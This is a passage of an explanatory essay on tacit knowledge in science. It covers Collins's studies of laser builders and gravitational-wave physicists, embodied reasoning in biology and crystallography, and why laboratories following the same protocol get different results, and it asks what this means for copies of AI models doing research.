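| Ostensive | Words and pictures cannot convey it, but showing can | How thick the ring of grease should look |
| Unrecognised | The expert does it without knowing that it matters | The short wire on a copied laser |
| Uncognised | People do it without knowing how they do it | Forming grammatical sentences in one's native language |

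The categories overlap, and Collins puts the greasing of the thread under three of them. The fifth category played little part in the sapphire case because physicists in Glasgow and Moscow already shared the same general scientific language.

In his 2010 book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins sorted tacit knowledge differently, by what prevents people from making it explicit. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, his reply to two reviewers of the book, explains the three kinds that resulted.

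Relational tacit knowledge is unsaid "for no deep reason", either because somebody is keeping a secret or because they have not realised what a colleague needs to hear. People can make any piece of it explicit, but not all of it at once. Much of what the laser builders had to learn was of this kind, such as the need to keep the wire short, which anybody can now write down.

Somatic tacit knowledge is a matter of what bodies can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Here the obstacle lies in how human bodies and brains work. Polanyi gave a formula for staying upright, which Thornton quotes from Collins. A cyclist who is tilting at an angle α while travelling at speed v should steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. No human can ride by working this out, but a robot with fast enough reactions might. So science can make the skill explicit even though the explanation is useless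 to a learner. (Philosophers disagree about whether expertise of other kinds also requires a body.)

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. A cyclist who can balance can ride round an empty car park, but riding in traffic also requires a sense of what other road users expect, which varies from place to place. Language is another example, since no individual decides what counts as correct. In a 2010 article that the blog Knowledge Problem (2010) quotes, Collins said that individuals can only "borrow" this knowledge from society. Nobody can fully describe it or explain how people acquire it, and it changes as the community does. Collins thinks it cannot be made explicit as far as anyone can foresee, but allows that some future discovery might change this.

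A single skill usually involves all three. In Collins's example of a master baker, machines can do much of the work, but judging whether a loaf is good enough depends on what people expect of bread. Similarly, a robot might grease a thread perfectly but be unable to judge whether a Q of 100 million would convince a sceptical physicist in California.

### How contact makes laboratories different

When skill spreads by contact, what a laboratory can do depends partly on who its members know. Collins traced twelve transfers of know-how in the early history of the TEA laser, and nearly all followed earlier dealings or a direct or indirect acquaintance. One happened because a physicist had been best man at the wedding of someone at the other institution. The only Scottish laboratory learned from Americans who had done their doctorates in the same group as one of its members. Apart from one government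 laboratory that helped everybody, the British groups hardly cooperated. In eight of the fifteen possible pairs among the other six groups, neither group knew of the other's work on the laser, and no new contacts followed when Collins told them.

Some of the resulting differences were just gaps in knowledge. The laboratory that could not make its electrodes gained nothing from being out of touch with the one that filed them by hand. But isolation also led people to try different things. If every group had learned from one teacher who insisted on precise electrodes, it might have taken much longer to discover that banister rail was good enough. Two laboratories in the same industrial company were copying quite different designs, and each had reasons for thinking its own was better.

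Skill also changed what a group could observe, which is one test of whether variety is useful. For years, only the Moscow group could detect a certain property of sapphire. Skill influenced what people thought was worth attempting, too. One physicist told Collins that lining up a helium-neon laser takes so much patience that nobody would believe it could work without knowing that it had worked before. A group that has seen a difficult thing done, or trusts the people who did it, will persist longer than a group that has only read about it. Laboratories that follow the same written protocol may still differ for reasons like these.

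Scientists do not run out of unwritten knowledge as they write more of it down. Collins and Thorne stress that new techniques keep introducing habits that nobody has yet explained. The length of the laser's wire is now in print, but this year's experiments probably depend on similar details that nobody has published.

### Could a model write down what experts leave out?

Copies of an AI model would have some advantages over the Glasgow physicists. They have no careers to protect from one another, so they have little reason to conceal things, although the companies that own different models do. Copies also start with the same sense of what is worth mentioning, which should reduce mismatched salience between them. When a copy does its research on a computer, the computer can log every command, including those whose importance nobody has recognised. A human laboratory would have to film every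 hour at the bench to get a comparable record.

Because the copies share a sense of what matters, a copy that gives the others a summary instead of the full log will tend to leave out whatever they would all have overlooked.

Some of what people leave out would be easy to supply. Collins suggests that experimenters report how many months and attempts their first success took, and how many attempts the experiment still takes. This could help a copy of an AI model. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues followed soon gave up their most ambitious aims, but they might have kept trying if they had been told that the original work needed 165 runs.

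There is now evidence that a model can sometimes describe skills that experts cannot easily describe themselves. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) studied how tutors respond to a child's mistake in mathematics, using 700 short written exchanges between tutors and pupils in the first to fifth grades. Each ended with a pupil's error, a novice's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. An earlier team had interviewed four expert tutors about their reasoning and turned the answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the exchanges to GPT-4o and asked it to work out how the experts were thinking. One typical result was an eight-step guide.

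They then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics and gave them different guides, or none. Another run of GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful and how caring they were. Without a guide, the novices scored 0.84 points below the experts on average. With the guide from the interviews, the gap was 0.43, and with the model's guide it disappeared. When GPT-4o itself wrote the replies, it also scored about a quarter of a point higher with the model's guide than with the experts' own.

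The model's guide conveyed something that the experts knew and had failed to tell, but its advantage came mainly from warmth, so the result is a less direct answer to Polanyi than it looks. The guide's first step was to acknowledge the pupil's effort, while the experts' guide listed encouragement as one of many options. Novices' replies were not significantly more useful with the model's guide than with the experts'. When Cho and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o general tutoring tips from two university websites, its replies scored about as well overall, though they were less useful. Any teacher could have said "start with some praise" if asked, so in Collins's terms this is relational knowledge, and the problem with the interviews seems to have been mismatched salience.

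The task was also unusually favourable, because the tutors worked in writing and the exchanges recorded everything they did. A transcript of conversations in the Glasgow laboratory would have included very little about the thickness of the grease. The scores came mostly from AI models, which agreed fairly well with experienced tutors on a sample of 40 replies, and nobody measured whether any child learned more. Still, the study shows that a model can recover some unstated rules from a record of what experts do, without asking them. A much weaker model could not, so this ability has probably grown as models have improved.

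If the method works for research, it will spread skill among copies very quickly, because one guide can go into every copy's context. It would do less to make the copies differ from one another. The model had to describe how "expert math teachers" think, and it produced one set of steps for all of them, which would tend to erase the differences between good teachers. To keep such differences, a company would have to extract a separate guide from each expert and give different guides to different copies.

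### Talk that never reaches the page

Collins and Thorne argue that models miss how scientists judge new ideas, which is more important than tricks of the trade. They say scientists decide whether to take a new idea seriously mostly by talking in small groups of people who trust each other. Little of this talk gets into print until the matter is nearly settled, so a model trained on text learns what scientists concluded, but not how they judged an idea when there was almost nothing to read about it.

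Collins and Thorne's main evidence is a paper that Collins sent to a few gravitational-wave physicists. Its author, a physics professor, argued that the standard detectors could not work. One physicist called it "professionally done", but they all recognised it as fringe science and chose not to study it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the style seemed wrong, the same few people kept citing one another, and arguments against relativity were out of date. Collins and Thorne say that physicists learn to make such judgements through years of apprenticeship and conversation. They also learn when to make an exception. Physicists considered Joseph Weber's surprising claims about his own detectors because he had earned their respect.

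However, several of these reasons would be easy to check from written records. A model with access to a database of publications could find out that an author had accomplished little or that a journal's contributors mostly cited each other. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might reach similar judgements from text alone, but they think it would also dismiss radical ideas that deserve a chance. They report no test of this. A simple one would be to give models a mixture of fringe papers and unusual but serious ones, with the authors' records attached, and compare the models' choices with those of physicists.

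In April 2025, Collins and Thorne tested 20 models on a variation of a well-known puzzle. In the original, a game-show contestant chooses one of three boxes, one containing a car and the others goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching wins the car two times out of three. Collins and Thorne asked what the contestant should do if the game took place after an apocalypse. All the models said to switch. The ten people whose answers the study used all considered that a survivor might prefer the goat, in which case staying would be the better choice.

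Collins and Thorne conclude that models fail as soon as a question has no precedent in writing, and that they seem to get cleverer only because people write more. Their experiment is too small to support such broad conclusions. The human participants had also just had the ordinary puzzle explained to them, so they had good reason to wonder why the altered version included an apocalypse. The broad claim also doesn't fit the events of 2026, when AI solved famous mathematical problems whose solutions nobody had written down. Collins and Thorne do make an exception for what they call hypernormal science, where everybody agrees on the rules and progress consists of solving set puzzles. Mathematics may qualify, although some of the AI proofs are hard to call routine. Their narrower point still holds, because the mathematical results do not show that a model can tell which odd idea is worth two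 years of a physicist's work.

### Recordings or membership?

If researchers pass on the missing judgement in conversation, a laboratory could record its meetings and give the transcripts to a copy of a model. Models can already handle speech, and Collins and Thorne accept that this might work in principle. They imagine placing a model among gravitational-wave physicists, to learn as Collins did during 45 years in their company. But they worry about the order in which a model would learn and about control over the speech it learns from. Collins never learned to judge papers quite as the physicists did, which he and Thorne attribute to his not having had a general training in physics first. Speech collected indiscriminately would also mix expert conversation with rumour. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, likewise suggests that models might one day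 acquire the equivalent of a human upbringing if they could understand speech and recognise objects well enough.

Even the leading sceptic does not say that only humans can learn these things. On his account, a copy would need the right conversations in a sensible order. Cho and colleagues' result gives some reason to think that a record of good judgements would teach a copy part of the skill. A few years of a group's discussions, with notes on which papers it read and which it threw out, would contain many examples of the kind their model learned from.

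Taking part would still teach people things that listening cannot. A listener cannot ask about what the speakers take for granted, and in cases of mismatched salience nobody mentions the important thing unless asked. The Glasgow physicists also learned by making changes while Checkhov watched. He said that an adjustment would make the reading worse, and it did when they tried it. A recording contains only the adjustments that somebody happened to make, and nobody corrects a listener who misunderstands it. This seems to matter most for practical skill, since the go-betweens had every detail of the laser but could not teach anybody to build it. It may matter less for judging papers, since Collins came to understand a good deal of gravitational-wave physics without running the experiments, though he did so by talking with physicists as well as listening to them.

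What people say also depends on who is listening. Nearly every laboratory in the laser study preferred to give information to those who had something to offer in return. Scientists might say less if they were being recorded for a thousand copies of an AI model, some of them working for rivals. They might say more to a copy that had helped their group for a year and whose notes stayed with the group. The participant need not be human, but it must be able to ask questions, try things, make mistakes and keep a confidence.

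Recordings also go out of date. A community's view of which ideas are promising changes, so a copy that learned from last year's meetings would need continued contact with the community to keep its judgement of new papers current. Copies that each kept in contact with a different group would probably come to trust different people and take different unlikely ideas seriously, and so would differ in which new ideas they were willing to consider.

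## What does a scientist's body contribute to research?

The Glasgow physicists needed their hands, and occasionally their noses, to learn how to hang a sapphire crystal. A scientist's body can supply observations, such as how a greased thread feels. It may also supply ways of reasoning, if people work out how a thing moves partly by making or imagining the movement themselves. But most human bodies are alike, so they could contribute much the same things to every scientist's work. Bodies make researchers differ only if people with different bodies observe or think of different things, and the best-known cases are surprisingly weak evidence of that.

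### Shells by touch

Geerat Vermeij, a biologist who has been blind since the age of three, studies the shells of snails and clams with his fingers. KQED's *Touching the Secret World of Mollusk Shells* describes how he feels the whole shell, including its thickness, its grooves and the number of its spines. *To Sea With A Blind Scientist* (Vermeij 1989), an address he gave in 1988, describes how his main line of research began. As a graduate student on the Pacific island of Guam, he noticed that many of the shells on the reef flats were broken, despite being thick and strong. Crabs and fish had been breaking them. He came to suspect that the knobs, spines, tight coils and narrow openings of tropical shells were armour. Shells he had collected on Atlantic coasts had less of it than shells from similar places in the western Pacific. In 1975 it occurred to him that snails had also had much less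 of it during the first 400 million years of their history.

Vermeij's career shows that a person can do first-rate work in a visual science without sight. An official at the US National Science Foundation at first refused to pay for Vermeij's fieldwork in the Indian Ocean because he could not imagine a blind person doing it. Blindness may even have helped Vermeij discover the armour, because someone who handles every shell learns how thick it is without deciding to measure it, unlike someone who works from photographs.

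But a broken shell is easy to see, and Vermeij did not say that touch gave him the idea. In his account, collecting in several oceans and reading a great deal mattered at least as much. His Braille library covered more than 8,000 publications. He insisted that he does what his sighted colleagues do. He was speaking to the National Federation of the Blind and arguing that blind people should have the same chances in science, so he had a reason to stress what he shared with his colleagues. Journalists also have a reason to emphasize his use of touch.

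One career can't show whether a scientist's body affects what they notice. People tell Vermeij's story because he made discoveries, but they don't tell the stories of blind biologists whose touch led to nothing new, or of sighted ones who also noticed broken shells. A fairer test would give the same trays of shells to blind and sighted specialists with similar training and compare what they noticed.

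### Feeling the strain in a protein

*Modeling Proteins, Making Scientists* (Myers 2007) gives more systematic evidence that scientists reason with their bodies. The anthropologist Natasha Myers spent four years among researchers who work out the shapes of proteins, many of them using X-ray crystallography. A crystallographer fires X-rays at a crystal of the protein and records how they scatter. A mathematical procedure, the Fourier transform, helps turn the scattering patterns into a three-dimensional map of where the electrons probably are. The crystallographer then fits the protein's building blocks, amino acids, into the map on a computer screen. To check the model, the crystallographer calculates the map it would produce and compares that with the observed one. Software at the time could not do the fitting alone, and building a model often took nine months.

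In the study, a professor called Diane Griffin described seeing a student's model with part of the chain bent in an impossible way. As she talked, she twisted her arms, neck and torso into the model's shape and said she could feel "the pain that the molecule is in". Then she pulled one arm back with the other to show the correct fold. She also used this sense to judge ideas. When colleagues at a meeting discussed how a protein she had modelled might work, she would close her eyes, picture its parts and conclude that two of them were too far apart.

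Myers found the same habit in men and women. One former college football player used a finger and the palm of his other hand to act out how charged parts of his protein interact. Students who had not yet built a model of their own rarely gestured when they described a protein, and the gestures they did make were vague.

This contrast between experts and novices fits the idea that moving helps crystallographers think, but familiarity could also explain it. People who have spent nine months on a model know its shape well, and may gesture more precisely whether or not the gestures help them think. A test would be to have crystallographers look for faults in a set of models while keeping still, and see whether they miss more than when they can move. AlphaFold, the AI system whose developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, predicts the shapes of proteins without a body, so having one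 is not the only way to get such answers.

Even if crystallographers reason with their bodies, this does little to make the members of a research group think differently from one another. Griffin wanted every student to feel the same strain in the same bad model. Her crystallographers did have a feel for different proteins, because each knew best the ones they had built, but that difference came from their past work rather than their bodies.

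Physicists sometimes talk as if they were the physical system they are studying, even when it is nothing like a human body. *When I come down I'm in the domain state* (Ochs, Gonzales and Jacoby, 1996) analyses how physicists use talk, gestures and graphs together to make sense of their research. The title quotes a physicist, whose "I" refers partly to the speaker and partly to the system, which changes state as it moves down the graph. Ochs and colleagues argue that speaking this way helps physicists understand one another and reach a working consensus. If so, it tends to make a group's views more alike. The speaker's own body matters little here, since a physicist's height, for example, would not change the imagined movement down the graph.

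The most famous example is Barbara McClintock, the geneticist who discovered that some pieces of genetic material in maize can change position on the chromosomes. In her 1983 biography, *A Feeling for the Organism*, Evelyn Fox Keller reported that McClintock knew her plants individually and, when absorbed in her microscope, felt as if she were down among the chromosomes. McClintock was often recalling these feelings decades later, and scientists who turn out to be wrong may feel just as close to their material. Her body was not unusual, and on Keller's account she differed from other scientists in how long and how closely she looked at single plants.

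### Can conversation replace practice?

Philosophers and sociologists have argued for decades about whether an expert needs a body. In 1967 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus claimed that computers would never have humanlike intelligence without bodies to move around and experience the world. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat answered with the case of Madeleine, a woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been severely disabled from birth, yet she spoke fluently about the world. Dreyfus and another philosopher, Evan Selinger, replied that what mattered was that Madeleine still had a body with a front and a back.

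Harry Collins, who studied the laser builders and the sapphire measurements, took a position between them. He argued that a community needs suitable bodies to develop its concepts, but an individual member can acquire those concepts through talk. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) illustrates this with chairs. People talk about chairs as they do because human knees bend, and a society of creatures with different knees would have different furniture and language. But one such creature could learn to recognise and discuss chairs if it grew up among people who sit on them.

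Collins and Evans call the ability to talk as practitioners do "interactional expertise", and contrast it with "contributory expertise", which includes being able to do the work. Sports coaches who never played and managers of technical projects may have only interactional expertise. The strongest form of Collins and Evans's hypothesis is that a person who has only talked with practitioners could, in principle, become as fluent as a practitioner in any test that uses language alone.

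They offered this as a bold conjecture that they did not really believe. In 2007 they began testing people who had been blind from a very early age, hoping to find the point at which the hypothesis failed, and were surprised not to find it. They have since accepted that the hypothesis needs modifying, because some conditions present from birth affect how the brain develops. They also concede that Sacks's account of Madeleine is not reliable evidence, since he wrote it for another purpose.

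Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, object that Collins misunderstands what having a body involves, and that his sociological approach makes the misunderstanding worse. Rodrigo Ribeiro found that people more deeply immersed in practical work understood it better, which is some evidence that practice helps. Collins and Evans answer that such people also hear more of the conversation that goes with the work, so the finding does not separate the effect of doing from the effect of talking. That is fair, but it leaves the question open, because people who have talked with practitioners for years have usually watched them work as well.

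Much of the dispute depends on what "understanding" means. Collins and Evans mean what a person can demonstrate in conversation, and they agree that nobody learns to perform a practice from talk alone. A question-and-answer test will not persuade anyone who thinks that understanding a laser includes getting one to work. Research needs both the ability to discuss a practice and the ability to perform it, though not always in the same person. A committee deciding which detector to fund needs members who can judge the designs, but someone else can build it.

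### A sociologist answers as a physicist

Collins tested the idea on himself. He had spent about ten years among gravitational-wave physicists, but could not do their calculations, contribute to their papers or help build their apparatus. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins 2016), a physicist in the field set seven technical questions, and Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist each answered them. Nine other physicists in the field then read both sets of answers and tried to identify Collins's. Seven could not tell, and two picked Collins as the real physicist.

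The test's rules helped him. According to Collins and Evans, it included no mathematical questions and no personal ones, such as who had supervised the candidate's doctorate. The organisers also edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. The test shows that one unusually persistent outsider could explain and judge technical matters about as well as an insider, at least in seven written answers.

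By 2015 Collins was spending much less time with the physicists, and he took a harder test to see whether his expertise had faded. The test had eight questions, and markers gave each answer 1 to 4 points, for a maximum of 32.

| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists unfamiliar with the field |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists (average) | 27 | 19 |
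| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department (average) | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work (average) | 17 | 19 |

The three astronomers and astrophysicists worked in the same department as the specialists, and the one who scored best had learned about the field from talks and papers over the years. On average the three did much worse than Collins, so on these questions his long conversations with the specialists helped him more than professional training in a neighbouring field helped them. The groups were tiny, and the two-point gap between Collins and the specialists may be due to chance. Social scientists unfamiliar with the field could barely tell the groups apart, which suggests that non-specialists may be poor judges of how much an AI model understands.

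Because Collins was no longer around physicists, he missed a change in their main reason for building a detector underground. He was sure the reason they gave was wrong. He thought the main aim was to escape small changes in gravity caused by moving air, which requires only a shallow site. That had been correct ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that tiny ripples in the earth's surface were a more serious problem, and escaping those requires a much deeper site.

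These tests measure whether an outsider can join a community, not whether the outsider brings anything new to it. Collins passed by giving the answers a physicist would give, and an unfamiliar but correct answer might well have exposed him as an outsider. If a copy of an AI model passed the same test, it would show that it could converse like a physicist without having a physicist's body, but it would not have added a new point of view.

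Imitation tests with blind people are more relevant to variety. Collins reports that blind people are much better at passing as sighted than sighted people are at passing as blind. He thinks this is because blind people spend their lives among sighted people's conversation, while few sighted people hear much of blind people's. So people with unusual bodies do know things that the majority does not, but if he is right, the majority could learn much of this by listening. The tests also covered everyday knowledge, and nobody has shown that it leads to different scientific hypotheses.

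Collins thinks that language models' lack of a body need not stop them from understanding a science, because they learned from the writing of people with bodies. He has long argued that the difficulty is computers' inability to become members of a society. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) asked several models to write up a supposed discovery by LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, of a black hole 1,000 times as heavy as the sun merging with a neutron star ten times as heavy as the sun. Only one or two models pointed out that a neutron star cannot be heavier than about 2.5 suns, and none pointed out that the black hole was too heavy for LIGO to detect in such a merger. In answer to another question, some models made suggestions that ignored basic facts about the detectors, such as their fixed orientation.

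Collins and colleagues attribute the strange suggestions to the models' lack of the outlook that comes from working with the experiment. But Collins never built a detector either, so his own case suggests that the right conversations would supply that outlook. The limit on a neutron star's mass is also in textbooks, and the models may have gone along with a false premise because they were asked to write a paper and not invited to check the claim. Collins and colleagues do not name these models or say how many there were, and their main experiment used GPT-5.1, which is several versions behind the models of late 2026.

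### Cameras, fingertips and the same habits

Observations are the easiest of a body's contributions to give to a copy of an AI model. A sensor turns light, pressure or the presence of a chemical into numbers, which a copy can read. The copies need not be limited to human senses. One could work with an infrared camera, another with a sensor that measures how a surface gives when pressed, and another with underwater microphones, so their observations would differ from the first day. A robot that picked up every shell on a reef could routinely record each shell's thickness, which is the advantage that touch may have given Vermeij.

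Copies with different sensors would not necessarily find different things interesting. If their shared training had inclined them to treat broken shells as spoiled specimens, a hundred copies with a hundred kinds of robotic finger might all throw the broken shells away without trying to find out what had broken them.

Lacking a sense may matter as much as having an unusual one. Vermeij could not see the shells he studied, so he had to learn all he could from touch. A company could imitate this by withholding camera images from some copies and giving them only touch-sensor readings. If both groups of copies examined the same shells, any consistent difference in their hypotheses would be due to the senses they had used. This would be a cleaner experiment than comparing blind and sighted people, who also differ in their education and how others have treated them.

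Practical skill is harder to supply. *Beyond the Desk* (Hou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 people who do hands-on research, in fields from nuclear fusion to the study of wild primates. The interviewees used AI mainly at their computers, for tasks such as programming and planning, and gave three kinds of reason for not using it more at the bench or in the field.

A mistake in hands-on research can waste months of work. One neuroscience student spends months training a rat before an operation of eight to sixteen hours to implant sensors in its brain, and bad advice could kill the animal. AI tools are also hard to use in some places. A fusion laboratory bans phones, laptops and even paper notebooks from its clean room to prevent contamination. The scientists also thought that AI could not match their unwritten skills. One can tell about fifteen chimpanzees apart by sight.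 Another had tried to get help from ChatGPT with a faulty walking robot at a remote field site, but could not describe how it was moving.

The first two obstacles have little to do with bodily knowledge. A more reliable model would reduce the danger of bad advice, and a sensor built into the clean room would not need to be carried in. Even the trouble with the robot might disappear if the model could watch a video of it. But Hou and colleagues point out that video would not capture how a fuel capsule feels when a physicist handles it with fine tools. Force sensors could record some of that, though a copy of the model would also have to learn which readings meant something was wrong.

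These were opinions, mostly from people early in their careers, and most of them were thinking of chatbots when they talked about AI. Hou and colleagues relied on demonstrations and descriptions because they could not watch the delicate work. Still, the people who do a job are a good source on what can go wrong in it. One scientist described dropping a pipette, the tube used to transfer small amounts of liquid. The scientist has to put down whatever is in the other hand, replace the pipette and decide whether the gloves are now contaminated. A machine would need a long chain of decisions to do what people do here without planning.

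Robots in 2026 mainly suit work that is done at large scale or defined in advance. According to Hou and colleagues, robotic arms can transfer and dilute liquids, but they are expensive and inflexible. Companies use them for large-scale production, while most university laboratories still do these jobs by hand. Drones and field robots usually carry out missions defined in advance. One scientist worked at a company that had considered automating the placement of fragile clusters of cells under a microscope, but decided that a person would be quicker and more reliable. He also said that some tasks come up only once, so it isn't worth training a machine to do them.

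Copies of a model can therefore get robot bodies most easily for routine work, but much of the variety among laboratories comes from work that isn't routine. The primate researcher in the study once built his apparatus in the Republic of Congo from driftwood and whatever else he could find, much as an American group had made laser electrodes from banister rail. A robot that could work only with standard parts would have had to wait for a delivery. If a company gave all its copies the same model of robot arm in identical rooms, their measurements would be easier to compare, but any fault in the arm would affect all of those measurements.

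## Why do laboratories get different results from the same protocol?

Researchers who work with mice have spent decades trying to make their laboratories identical. Inbred strains help because all the mice of one strain and sex have the same genes. Scientists in different countries can buy a strain from the same breeder and, in principle, repeat one another's experiments. According to the University of Alberta's *Mouse Behaviour*, people sometimes assumed that moving an experiment to another laboratory would raise or lower every strain's scores but leave the differences between strains unchanged.

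Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek (1999), in *Genetics of mouse behavior*, tested that assumption in Portland, Edmonton and Albany. In a later lecture, *Genes, Environments, and Mouse Behavior*, Crabbe (2004) describes the preparations, which took several hundred emails. The three laboratories used identical apparatus, food, bedding and lighting schedules, changed the cages equally often and set up matings on the same day. They then tested 379 mice of eight genetic types on six behaviours: how much a mouse moved about, whether it ventured into the exposed arms of a raised maze (a standard test of anxiety), how well it kept its footing on a turning rod, how it learned to escape from water, how active cocaine made it and how much alcohol it chose to drink.

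A mouse's strain mattered most on every task except the maze. On the alcohol test, the strains ranked almost identically in all three cities. But mice seemed less anxious in Edmonton than elsewhere, and some strains responded to cocaine differently there. The cocaine result is more troubling. If every mouse in Edmonton had been a bit livelier, comparing two strains would have given the same result as elsewhere. When the laboratory affects some strains and not others, which geneticists call an interaction between genes and environment, the result depends on the city.

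Nobody found the cause. Researchers commonly blamed the stress of shipping for odd behaviour in bought mice, so the team had tested shipped and home-bred mice side by side and found almost no difference between them.

Crabbe suspected that the people running the tests caused the differences. In another laboratory, twelve experimenters had dipped the tails of 8,034 mice in hot water over several years and timed how long each mouse took to pull its tail out. The best predictor of that time was who held the mouse, followed closely by the mouse's strain. A new experiment with 192 mice confirmed that the experimenter affected the result. Sorge, Martin and colleagues reported in 2014 that the smell of men stresses rodents and dulls their pain, so a scientist's body can influence an experiment without the scientist noticing.

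The larger differences between strains have nevertheless been largely consistent across laboratories and decades. The team's fuller analysis of the three-city trial, *Different data from different labs* (2003), again found that strain was usually the strongest influence. *Stability of inbred mouse strain differences in behavior and brain size* (Wahlsten, Bachmanov and colleagues, 2006) compared new results with those from experiments 30 to 50 years earlier. For alcohol drinking and general activity, most correlations between old and new strain averages were between 0.85 and 0.98, at least as high as for brain weight. Strain averages on the anxiety maze were much less dependable. They often differed dramatically between laboratories, and changed even when one laboratory moved within the same university.

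MacKay and Anholt (2007) estimated that the interactions in the 2006 study averaged 17% of the main effects for activity and 18% for drinking. Interactions this large won't hide the difference between a strain that drinks a lot of alcohol and one that drinks almost none, but they could easily hide or reverse a small difference.

### Stirred or shaken

Sometimes people do find the cause, and it can be very small. *Sorting Out the FACS* (Hines, Su and colleagues, 2014) describes an example. Two American laboratories, in Berkeley and Boston, were studying the different kinds of cell in the human breast. Each broke up donated tissue with enzymes, attached fluorescent labels to the cells and ran them through a machine that sorts cells by their labels. The methods and reagents seemed identical, yet each laboratory kept getting its own pattern of cells and could not reproduce the other's.

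They solved the problem by working side by side. One laboratory had been stirring the tissue while the enzymes worked, and the other had been shaking it. Both are ordinary ways to mix something, so neither group had thought to mention which it used. The same kind of unstated skill had delayed the laser builders, although here both groups were experts. A protocol from the Boston group, the Polyak Lab's *Purification of cells from primary human breast tissue*, asks for two to eight hours of "constant agitation", which could mean shaking, but it then specifies a magnetic stirrer.

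Three laboratories that study ageing in worms set out to find such details. Fight Aging!'s *Coverage of the Caenorhabditis Intervention Testing Program* recounts that Gordon Lithgow, one of their leaders, had reported a treatment that lengthened worms' lives, and that another group could not repeat the result. In 2013 the US National Institute on Aging set up a programme in which Lithgow's laboratory in California, Monica Driscoll's in New Jersey and Patrick Phillips's in Oregon would all test the same drugs. Their 2017 *Nature* article, *A long journey to reproducible results*, describes their efforts to get matching results.

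The worms live for about three weeks on a jelly called agar, and somebody checks on them until they die. *NIA Caenorhabditis Intervention Testing Program* (Driscoll, Sedore and colleagues, 2025) reports that the laboratories at first recorded the day of death in slightly different ways. According to American Laboratory's *NAS Calls it Replicability; We Call it Method Transfer*, they had also measured lifespan from different points in a worm's life, and the handler's technique made a considerable difference. The three groups eventually bought agar from the same batches, used the same model of incubator and agreed to count a worm as alive if it responded in any way to a prod with a platinum wire. Their staff still talk every week to keep their procedures from diverging.

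The programme's first results, published in *Impact of genetic background and experimental reproducibility on identifying chemical compounds* (Lucanic, Plummer and colleagues, 2017), showed practically no overall difference in lifespan between the three laboratories. However, results still varied between repeats within each laboratory. Running the same test a month later could change the result as much as switching to another species of worm. In Driscoll and colleagues' more recent figures, which cover all the programme's published drug trials, differences between laboratories account for 2% of the variation in lifespan, while differences between trials, experimenters and plates within a laboratory account for 15%.

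After the laboratories resolved their disagreements about procedure, the researchers unexpectedly found that in some strains, a batch of worms would either start dying early or live long, with few batches in between. The worms seem to switch between two ways of ageing. The researchers ruled out the site, the experimenter, the batch of reagents and the overall temperature as causes, but they did not find what determines which way a batch ages. If each laboratory had kept its own definition of the day of death, everyone would probably have blamed the split on sloppy work.

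The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) argues that failures to repeat a result can help science when somebody investigates and resolves them. The breast-cell disagreement helped because it revealed that the way of mixing affects the outcome. A disagreement caused by three ways of recording the date of death, however, reveals nothing about ageing. The two kinds of disagreement look the same until somebody traces them, and many disagreements have no cause worth tracing. *Computational Analysis of Lifespan Experiment Reproducibility* (Petrascheck and Miller, 2017) points out that genetically identical worms in identical conditions differ so much in lifespan that a small real effect is hard to detect twice.

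### How a larger experiment can be less accurate

Variation between laboratories can be useful even if nobody ever explains it. To see why, write the result of an experiment in one laboratory as

result = θ + b + e

where θ is the average effect of the treatment across all laboratories, b is the amount by which the effect in this laboratory differs from that average, and e is the chance error that comes from testing a limited number of animals. The b might come from the noise in the building, the microbes in the animals' guts or the person holding the mouse. Testing more animals shrinks e. It does nothing to b, because every animal in the building hears the same noise.

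Suppose a drug reduces the damage from a stroke by 40% on average, b is typically 10 percentage points either way (its standard deviation), and the chance error, e, is typically 8 points in a laboratory with 24 animals. The scientists there calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range that should include the true value in 95% of experiments. Because they use data from only their own animals, the range allows for e but not for b, and it will include 40% in only about 78% of experiments.

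If the laboratory uses four times as many animals, the chance error and the width of the range both halve. The result looks much more convincing, but the range now includes 40% only about 53% of the time. The scientists have measured the effect in their own building very precisely, and a laboratory elsewhere that tries to repeat the work will get a different answer even if neither has made a mistake. If the scientists had instead divided the original 24 animals among four laboratories, the four values of b would have partly cancelled out, and a range of the original width would have included 40% about 90% of the time.

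Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues looked for this pattern in real data in *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples* (2018). They took 50 published studies of whether cooling rats or mice after a stroke limits brain damage. On average, cooling reduced the damaged volume by 47.8%, which they treated as the true effect. They then simulated 100,000 experiments of 24 animals each for each of four designs. The simplest design drew all the animals' results from the range reported by one randomly chosen study, and the others drew them from the ranges reported by two, three or four studies.

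| Laboratories sharing 24 animals | Interval includes the average effect | Experiment fails to detect any effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 18% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% |
| 3 | 83% | 13% |
| 4 | 87% | 13% |

Adding just a second laboratory brought most of the benefit. Giving a single laboratory more animals made its estimates narrower but less often right, as in the example above. Voelkl and colleagues found that using more laboratories also helped with twelve other treatments for stroke, heart attack and breast cancer. But in very small experiments, with only 12 animals, the share that failed to detect the effect of cooling rose from 30% with one laboratory to 36% with three.

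These were simulations, and they somewhat favored designs that average over laboratories. The standard of truth was itself an average over many laboratories, so such designs were bound to come closer to it. The simulations are useful for estimating the size of the improvement, but that estimate may also be too large. The original studies used different strains and sometimes different species, and Voelkl and colleagues acknowledge that a planned trial with one strain would have less variation to average out. Still, some results differed between laboratories in the three-city mouse trial, which used the same strains and closely matched conditions.

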